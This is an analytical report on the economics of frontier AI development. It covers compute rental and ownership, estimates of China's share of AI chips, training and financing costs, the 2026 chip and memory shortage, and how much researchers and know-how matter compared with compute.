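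Renting can also be quicker than building. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's estimated total five months earlier. xAI had been the only independent lab to own most of its chips, and a large part of them are now rented to a competitor with better models.

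The disadvantage of renting is the price. Even Google, which has the world's largest stock of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour, compared with $3.30 to $3.96 on long contracts in August 2025 for chips of the kind Google is probably renting. The hyperscalers' 71% share matters because a lab that owns no chips is exposed to such increases whenever it needs more capacity or renews a contract, and its suppliers may prefer to keep the chips for themselves.

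Compute alone doesn't put a lab in the lead either. Meta's lab had about as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, within the margin of error, but eight months later Meta's best model was six months behind Anthropic's.

### Why estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI has published three figures for China's share of AI compute: just over 5% for chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about 10% for chips that had ended up in China (the October 2026 estimate), and 15% for large clusters in China in May 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds up China's chips by source and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or more than an eighth of the world total.

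ChinaTalk's breakdown can reconcile most of these figures. Each row of the table below adds one more source of chips. The world total is 20 million H100-equivalents in the first two rows and 20.2 million from the third row onwards, where it includes Chinese chips that Epoch's total leaves out.

| Source of chips, to about the end of 2025 | Added (millions) | Running total (millions) | Share of world |
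| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that China bought legally | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2% |
| Huawei's chips | 0.70 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 0.20 | 1.36 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45–0.66 | 1.82–2.02 | 9–10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1.03 | 2.84–3.05 | 14–15% |

The second row is close to Epoch AI's 5%, which covers legally imported chips and Huawei's but not those of other Chinese chipmakers. The fourth row includes all compute physically in China and matches the customs-based 10%. It uses ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling as the lower estimate and Epoch AI's median as the higher one. The match may be partly coincidence, since the customs figure also covers much of 2026 and probably misses some smuggled chips.

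The last row measures the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. Epoch AI's figures include no equivalent, because even the smuggling estimate covers only chips that were moved into China, as Epoch points out.

Epoch AI's 15% isn't directly comparable with the last row, because it comes from a list of known computing clusters and counts only those inside China. The main reason it is higher than 10% is probably that it dates from May 2025 rather than December. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it doubled between May and December 2025. China's stock grew more slowly, partly because legal sales of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, stopped in April. If China already had two-thirds of its year-end total in May, its share then would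 have been 12–13%.

Gaps in the list could account for the rest. It covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025, so finding or missing a few large clusters could shift a country's share by several percentage points. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese data as a lower bound because China discloses so little. But the list also omits many American chips, so China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%.

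#### Which figure to use

The 5% is the share of compute that Chinese companies own on the books, and the 10% is the share they would still have if foreign cloud companies cut them off. The 14–15% is the best figure for what Chinese developers can train with, although ChinaTalk doubts that they can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, because the heaviest traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, so the engineers' distance from it matters little. A bigger obstacle is that the rented chips are spread over many sites.

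All these shares compare chips by peak speed, which can understate or overstate how useful they are. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Huawei's chips, by contrast, may not reach their advertised speed.

Smuggling and renting are also very hard to measure. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9–24% of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. But the newest evidence suggests the figure for smuggling could be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 945 H100-equivalents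 per megawatt, that would be about 1.4 million, twice Epoch's median, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Even so, smuggling on that scale is small compared with what American companies are adding. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, roughly as much compute as was in all of China at the end of 2025.

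## Why can so few developers get enough compute?

Many companies could pay for one large training run, but far fewer can also pay for the experiments that lead up to it and the chips to serve customers afterwards. In 2026 even a developer with enough money might have had to wait, because chipmakers couldn't keep up with orders and the largest buyers were reserving capacity years ahead.

### What one run costs

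The cost of training compute is fairly simple to calculate. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so at $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K2-Horizon (pretraining only) | 2 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |
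| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $690 million |

DeepSeek assumed the same $2 price when it published the cost of its V3 model in December 2024, and that price is still reasonable. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for about $5 an hour in March 2026, but it does more than twice as much computing as an H100.

The cost estimates are as uncertain as the compute estimates they are based on, so the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be ten times too high or too low. The leading 2026 models are missing because they lack compute estimates.

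The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which cites a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues. At those rates, a developer that paid $100 million for a leading training run would pay between $400 million and $1.2 billion for a leading run two years later.

Cottier's team also broke down the cost of developing several models, including GPT-4. They charged each model only for the share of the hardware's working life it used. Chips and other hardware made up roughly half to two-thirds of the total, research staff 30–50%, and energy only 2–6%.

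By a rough estimate, energy is still a small part of the cost of compute. A GB200 chip and its share of the server draw about 2.1 kilowatts, which costs 17 cents an hour if electricity is eight cents a kilowatt-hour. That is about 3% of the $5 an hour it cost to rent a similar chip. Developers have struggled to get enough power for their data centres, but they can easily afford the electricity.

### What the whole programme costs

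A final training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion, which break down roughly as follows:

- Computing for training: $4.1 billion
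- The rest of the cloud bill, presumably mostly for serving customers: $2.7 billion
- Staff and everything else: $2.9 billion

At the cost in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would account for about 1% of the training budget. Anthropic trained other models that year, some of them probably more expensive, but even ten runs of that size would have used only about a ninth of the budget. Experiments, failed attempts and work on later models must account for much of the rest.

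Spending has since grown several-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Spending forecasts have gone out of date within months. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend a combined total of nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models. Anthropic had spent about $19 billion by the end of September, so the combined total will pass $65 billion if OpenAI keeps to its plan.

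### Does DeepSeek show that entry is cheap?

People who think a newcomer can reach the frontier cheaply often cite the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek published for V3, the base model behind R1. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by $2 per chip-hour. The training took a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

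The published figure is the rental price of one successful run. It leaves out staff, data, earlier experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1, and it applies only if someone has a suitable cluster to rent out. Buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure, before adding the building and the network. DeepSeek's fleet has grown since then. The estimate of its current size is no more than about 50,000 Nvidia B300s, which would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. B300s cost more than that, so the upper limit is higher.

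People who cite DeepSeek are right that a final training run can be cheap if the developer gets a lot of capability from each unit of compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about six months behind the leader in September 2026, and its final run probably cost between $1 million and $130 million. A company that already had the chips, the staff and a working training recipe could afford that. But finding the recipe costs much more, and so does serving a model to millions of people.

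### Paying for a cluster

A newcomer's cluster of 100,000 GB200s would need about 209 megawatts for the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two recent sets of loans that give an idea of the price. One was $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic, and the other was $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment.

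Scaling that down to 209 megawatts gives about $7.2 billion for the hardware and $2.2 billion for the buildings, or $9.4 billion in all. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's chips and Google's differ in price and the loans may not cover every cost. Renting 100,000 chips at $5 an hour each would cost about $4.4 billion a year. Either way, the newcomer would have 253,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

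Anthropic couldn't have paid for its buildout in cash. When it announced the $50 billion programme in November 2025, it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Most of the money comes from lenders. A company set up for the purpose borrows it, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover some of their money from the hardware, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

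Broadcom's guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. The guaranteed debt, which is the largest part, carries 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Google similarly guarantees the rent on the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it applies less clearly to newcomers. Broadcom and Google profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, which gives them a reason to back its debts, and Anthropic's revenue had already grown about tenfold in a year. A start-up with no sales would find it much harder to get a supplier to guarantee $30 billion.

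### From a chip design to a working data centre

A developer with the money still depends on a long supply chain, and some of its stages have very few suppliers:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Two to three years for a new design |
| Making the processor | TSMC, for about 90% of the most advanced chips | Two to four years, sometimes longer |
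| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Up to about three years, judging by the expansion since 2023 |
| Data centre | Many developers and cloud companies | Usually one to three years |

Nvidia designs its AI processors but doesn't manufacture them. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts these into *logic dies*, the parts that do the calculations. This work requires extremely precise machines in rooms cleaner than an operating theatre, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. These rooms are a main reason new factories take years to build.

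The logic dies need fast access to the model's weights, which *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) provides. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, arranged so that data can move in and out much faster. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so when memory makers produce more HBM, they have less capacity for phone and laptop memory, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

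*Packaging* joins the logic dies and the memory stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC process called CoWoS for this. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production.

That 12% is an average over several generations of manufacturing, and the newest AI chips compete for the same generation, so they may have less room to take capacity from phones than the average suggests. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both need TSMC's "3-nanometre" production lines, which were about 70% busy in early 2025 and completely full by the end of the year.

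Finally, the chips go into servers and the servers into a data centre, which needs a large power connection and cooling. This stage has the most suppliers. Anthropic's five new sites belong to several data-centre developers, so construction can go ahead at all of them at once. Installing the hardware has also become quicker. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks.

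### The shortage of 2026

Power for data centres was the most common limit on new AI compute in 2024 and 2025. By spring 2026, the most common limit was chip production, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Customers had booked TSMC's next generation of production lines through 2028, and they had taken all the capacity of a planned factory in Arizona before construction began.

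Memory was also short, and the head of SK Hynix warned that the shortage could last until 2030. The packaging shortage, which was the main bottleneck in 2023, had eased, but it was reportedly still why analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

CNAS partly blames the shortage on chipmakers' caution. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. They had reason to be careful. During the pandemic, customers ordered extra chips to make sure they got some, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders lost money. Repeated booms and busts have also cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

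Much of this evidence comes from executives, who have an interest in telling investors that demand is enormous. Rental prices are better evidence because customers paid them. In spring 2026, the H100, a chip from the ChatGPT era, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though AI computing normally gets cheaper as better chips appear. The B200's rental price rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March. By May, Epoch AI put the year's rise in rental prices at about 30%.

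The shortage slowed the growth in supply but did not stop it. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand has grown even faster, and in mid-November Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described it as outstripping supply.

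#### Why a newcomer waits longest

When suppliers can't serve everyone, they consider more than price in choosing customers. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less. It reportedly turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity. Long contracts cover much of the output of both processors and memory, so extra capacity may not be available at any price, according to CNAS.

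AI developers also reserve data-centre capacity far in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, so it is helping to fund one of its own largest customers. Five gigawatts is more than three times the capacity Anthropic was thought to have at the end of 2025.

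Newcomers can still get some chips. Thinking Machines was within a year of the frontier about 18 months after its founding, and SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google show that large clusters are sometimes available to rent. But SpaceX charged Google about three times the usual rate of a year earlier. A small developer might be able to afford that rate for a few thousand chips, but probably not for the hundreds of thousands it would need to overtake the leaders.

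### Is China more exposed than the United States?

A supply chain with so few suppliers is vulnerable to war, blockade and trade disputes. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace chips across industries and to model a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade.

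Much of a country's dependence on chips is indirect. A Chinese carmaker, for example, might import no chips itself but buy its brakes from a supplier that uses Taiwanese chips. Input-output tables can show this dependence, which a count of chip imports would miss.

The 2.7 ratio is a poor guide to AI because it covers all semiconductors. American developers get nearly all their AI chips from TSMC, so losing Taiwan would cut off most of their new supply. Chinese developers would suffer too. But Huawei makes some AI chips without using TSMC's factories, though it is short of advanced memory. The American lead in AI may therefore depend more on Taiwan than the ratio suggests.

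The United States also depends on China for some supplies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Five per cent is a small share of spending, but losing even one cheap material can stop a factory if nobody else supplies it.

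### How revenue buys compute

The leaders can also use revenue from their existing models to buy more chips. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI.

By August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year and OpenAI at more than $40 billion. Their combined rate had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year. Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue but OpenAI counts only its own share.

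In the third quarter, Anthropic spent on compute at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about 60% of that revenue. OpenAI planned to spend more on compute in 2026 than it was earning even in August, so it still needed investors and lenders. Revenue also helps a company raise money from them, because it gives them reason to believe the company can pay them back.

China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Applying that share to the August figures gives about $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. One reason is that text chatbots earn little in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese customers readily pay for video generation but not for general assistants, so Chinese developers increasingly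 rely on customers abroad.

Some developers can pay for compute with money other than AI revenue. Google and Meta can use their advertising profits, and Alibaba can use money from its online shops. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and, according to Asia Society, has no conventional business model. The 10% figure understates what companies like these could spend. The figure matters much more for start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no other large business to draw on.

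A shortage of chips can also reduce revenue. A developer without enough chips has to limit customers' use, raise prices or offer a weaker model, any of which can reduce sales. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times in March 2026 even while its revenue was growing rapidly. China's low AI revenue is therefore partly a result of its chip shortage and partly a cause of it.

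## How much of the lead comes from people and know-how rather than compute?

Extra compute accounts for most of the improvement in the best models between 2022 and early 2025, but it is less useful for predicting how rivals rank at any one time. Some developers get far more out of each chip than others, and they lose part of that advantage when staff leave for a competitor. China now has more researchers publishing at a leading AI conference than the United States, so a general shortage of trained people is unlikely to be the main constraint on its developers.

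### Separating compute from know-how

When one company's model beats another's, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company spent more on training or knew something its rival didn't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two statistically. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

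ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The terms on the right are:

- **Compute:** Ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.
- **Period:** This is what the whole field learned over time, for example from published techniques. The study divides the data into three periods of nine to twelve months.
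- **Developer:** This is the "secret sauce", or how much better a company's models do than their compute and date predict. It could come from better data, better engineering or a stronger model used as a teacher. The baseline is a group of small developers.
- **Remainder:** This is anything peculiar to one model, such as a specialised purpose or an experiment that went well.

Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first with the same compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

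By the same conversion, small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results. The factor for DeepSeek was only 2.3, so Microsoft used compute about 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek, though both are large developers. Models from a single company also varied a lot. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so even a skilled developer apparently can't count on repeating its best result.

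Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down two changes. One is the rise in the best score in their data, and the other is the fall in the compute needed for a modest score of about 15%:

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Flan-UL2 (Google) |
| To | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Minitron 4B (Nvidia) |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
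| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, enough to explain the whole improvement. The study's main result, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, comes from a similar breakdown of individual models' scores, in which compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

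### How far to trust the 80–90%

That result is about how the best models got so good, not why one company is ahead of another today. The study's comparison of 122 models from ten major developers comes closer to the second question. Compute explained 45% of the variation in their scores, and 36% was not explained by compute, date or developer.

The 80–90% figure is probably too high, even as an account of progress. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of in July 2026. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would account for 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise.

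The estimated effect of extra compute also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute explains about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Also using a lower compute figure for GPT-4.5 reduces that share to about half, although the lower figure would probably raise the 0.47 somewhat. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that outside source, scaling was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier. It is therefore safer to say that compute explains most of the rise than nearly all of it.

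The estimates for individual developers are least precise for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data can't show whether OpenAI was more efficient than a small developer. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. The study calculates compute from parameters and tokens, so it misses much of the compute that later models use for reinforcement learning and for long reasoning before they answer. When the researchers added the ten models back, scaling mattered less but remained the main driver of frontier progress.

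GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the estimated compute, which supports the same conclusion. The two came out a month apart, so general progress in the field can't explain much of the difference. OpenAI must have had better methods, or used more compute for the kinds of training and reasoning that the estimates miss.

### Below the frontier

Know-how matters much more for matching a score that someone else has already reached. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is close to 8,000-fold.

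Part of the 50-fold saving comes from leaving some compute out of the count. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, and 10^21.4 FLOP is about what the retraining alone would take. Someone starting from nothing would also have to train the larger model. The figure is realistic for a developer that already has a stronger model, as many do because of open-weight releases.

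The spread is even wider in mathematics. On a test of hard competition problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the compute, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold. Developers may have tuned some models specifically for mathematics.

Careful choice of data can also replace a good deal of scale. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to removing poor and duplicated training data. However, matching a model on several benchmarks is much easier than matching its general capability, and other techniques probably helped too.

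### What it costs to discover a better method

If developing new methods requires huge experiments, know-how depends partly on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

Most of the techniques took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design underlying almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do that in a little over a day. About half of the 36 techniques could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. A quarter needed almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these needed a large cluster for a short test. One method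 for spreading a model over many chips needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The compute needed per technique grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none. If this growth continues, Barnett expects a typical new technique in 2028 to take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That much compute costs about $1.4 million, which a mid-sized company could still easily afford.

These figures count only experiments reported in the papers. They leave out failed ideas, later full-scale tests, post-training techniques and everything closed labs don't publish. Those omissions could be very large, since final runs appear to have taken only a small part of Anthropic's training budget in 2025. A single idea may need only a few chips, but a lab that can test hundreds of ideas at large scale will find out sooner which ones work.

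### Where researchers train and work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) is the newest international count of AI researchers. It covers more than 10,000 authors of papers at the 2025 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective in the field, and uses the country of each author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

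| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of authors working there, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Share of authors working there, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| Share with a first degree from there, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Of those, share who also work there | 69% | 89% |
| Net gain or loss in the 2025 sample | −1,729 | +2,145 |

More of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, mainly because China trains so many of them and more now stay. In 2022, only 57% of Chinese graduates worked in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate count by The Economist, which found that half of the researchers presenting at the same conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

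The United States still gains far more people than it loses. For every American-trained researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio and the net figures in the table compare where people studied with where they work now, so they reflect moves over many years, not just 2025.

Few Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States go back. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-trained researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to China. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in September 2026, so even a few returning researchers can make a large difference.

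The net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's data, which don't cover researchers based in China. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants. But China has struggled to attract people from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The growth in its AI workforce has come from keeping its own graduates.

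A count of conference papers misses many of the people who build frontier models, because leading American companies publish less than they used to. That may be one reason the top institution changed from Google in 2022 to Peking University by 2025. The count shows that China has plenty of capable researchers, but not how many of them have worked on a very large training run.

#### DeepSeek's researchers

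DeepSeek has built such models, and its team can be studied in more detail because its papers list their authors. The Hoover Institution (2026) updated its 2025 study of the company to cover 356 authors of seven papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. Of the 271 whose career records it found, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% a year earlier.

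China can therefore train most of a near-frontier team by itself, but foreign experience is more common at the team's core. Only ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China, although the records for some of the others may be missing. The 80 authors who had worked or studied in the United States were also the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

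### The price of experienced staff

Companies compete hardest for the few people who have already led a large training run. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese feature on AI hiring, a headhunter says only about 200 people in China could lead one. Headhunters profit from scarcity, but a ByteDance recruiter similarly described a 2024 list of a few hundred target researchers. About a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining, according to a recruiter in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If all 200 people worked at those companies, each would have about 17 on average.

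Their pay reflects this. 智能涌现 reports packages of more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year for a few people at each company, and 5,000 yuan a day for some doctoral interns. ChinaTechNews puts top pay at only 20 million yuan, perhaps because it counts shares differently. American offers are higher. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites reports of up to $300 million over four years but says some reported figures are inflated. Meta's chief technology officer, for example, denied that the company had paid signing bonuses of $100 million.

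Even the highest of these figures is small beside the cost of chips. A $300 million package over four years comes to $75 million a year, and the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would cover a year's pay at that rate for more than 130 people. A company that can afford a frontier cluster can therefore also afford the people to run it, but even a brilliant team can't buy a cluster without funding.

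Experienced people are scarce partly because compute is scarce. Nobody can learn to run training on 10,000 chips without access to that many, and only a few companies have them. Researchers also tend to move to where the chips are. As Chinese start-ups cut back on general-purpose models in 2025, many of their technical staff went to ByteDance and Tencent, which were still investing, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). In the United States, four leading companies have hired more than 80 university professors over the past few years.

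### Does losing or hiring stars change the ranking?

Several labs lost well-known people in 2026, which gives a rough test of how much individuals matter. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June, two years after Google brought him back in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) describes departures from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026) covers those from Thinking Machines.

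| Lab | Who left | What the lab released next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper (June), chief scientist Jeff Dean (August) | Gemini 4 Argon in October, three points below the record |
| Alibaba | Lin Junyang, technical head of its Qwen models (March) | Qwen 3.8 Max in August, about five months behind the leader |
| DeepSeek | Ten of the nearly 300 authors of its V4 report | An improved V4 Pro in August, about six months behind |
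| OpenAI | About 50 people to Anthropic and Meta in a year | GPT-6 Astra in September, which set a record |
| Thinking Machines | Four co-founders in a year | First models on Epoch's index in July, less than a year behind |

All of these labs remained competitive. That is a weak test of the departures' effect, though, because much of the work on these models happened before people left, and any damage may take longer to appear. 万 also cites an Axios report that Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro partly because of low morale and lost staff.

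Hiring appears to help a company that already has the compute. Meta recruited eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks in 2025 while rebuilding its AI group, and over the year to April 2026 its distance from the record roughly halved. This suggests that a shortage of chips had not been Meta's main problem. Because the new team had a very large stock of chips, the improvement doesn't show what the same people could have done at a small start-up.

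DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that money and resources weren't a problem and that the company's greatest risk was failing to keep the team together. He had some reason to play down a shortage of chips, since he was raising money and DeepSeek has far fewer chips than its American rivals. But DeepSeek also gave important employees stock options, which fits his claim, and *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) reports that few people are known to have left since the company's first outside funding.

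This evidence suggests that talent is a separate bottleneck for individual companies but not for China as a whole. A company with money and chips can still fall behind because it lacks the right few dozen people, as Meta did. China's share of the world's AI researchers is much larger than its share of compute. If the number of researchers determined how fast China progressed, its best models should be much closer to the American ones.

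### How know-how reaches rivals

Researchers call the know-how they take with them a "recipe": the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and rarely write down in full. Knowing which experiments failed can be as valuable as knowing what worked, because the compute for one full experiment costs tens of millions of yuan or more, according to 智能涌现.

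Companies can gain a specific skill quickly by hiring people who have it. Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on models that combine text and images, joined ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance soon made rapid progress in the same area. Cheng Ye'an, a main contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot and worked on Kimi K3's coding abilities, an area where Z.ai had been strong. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews, so a company can learn even from people it never hires. These accounts come from recruiters and industry insiders, who may give individual hires too much credit.

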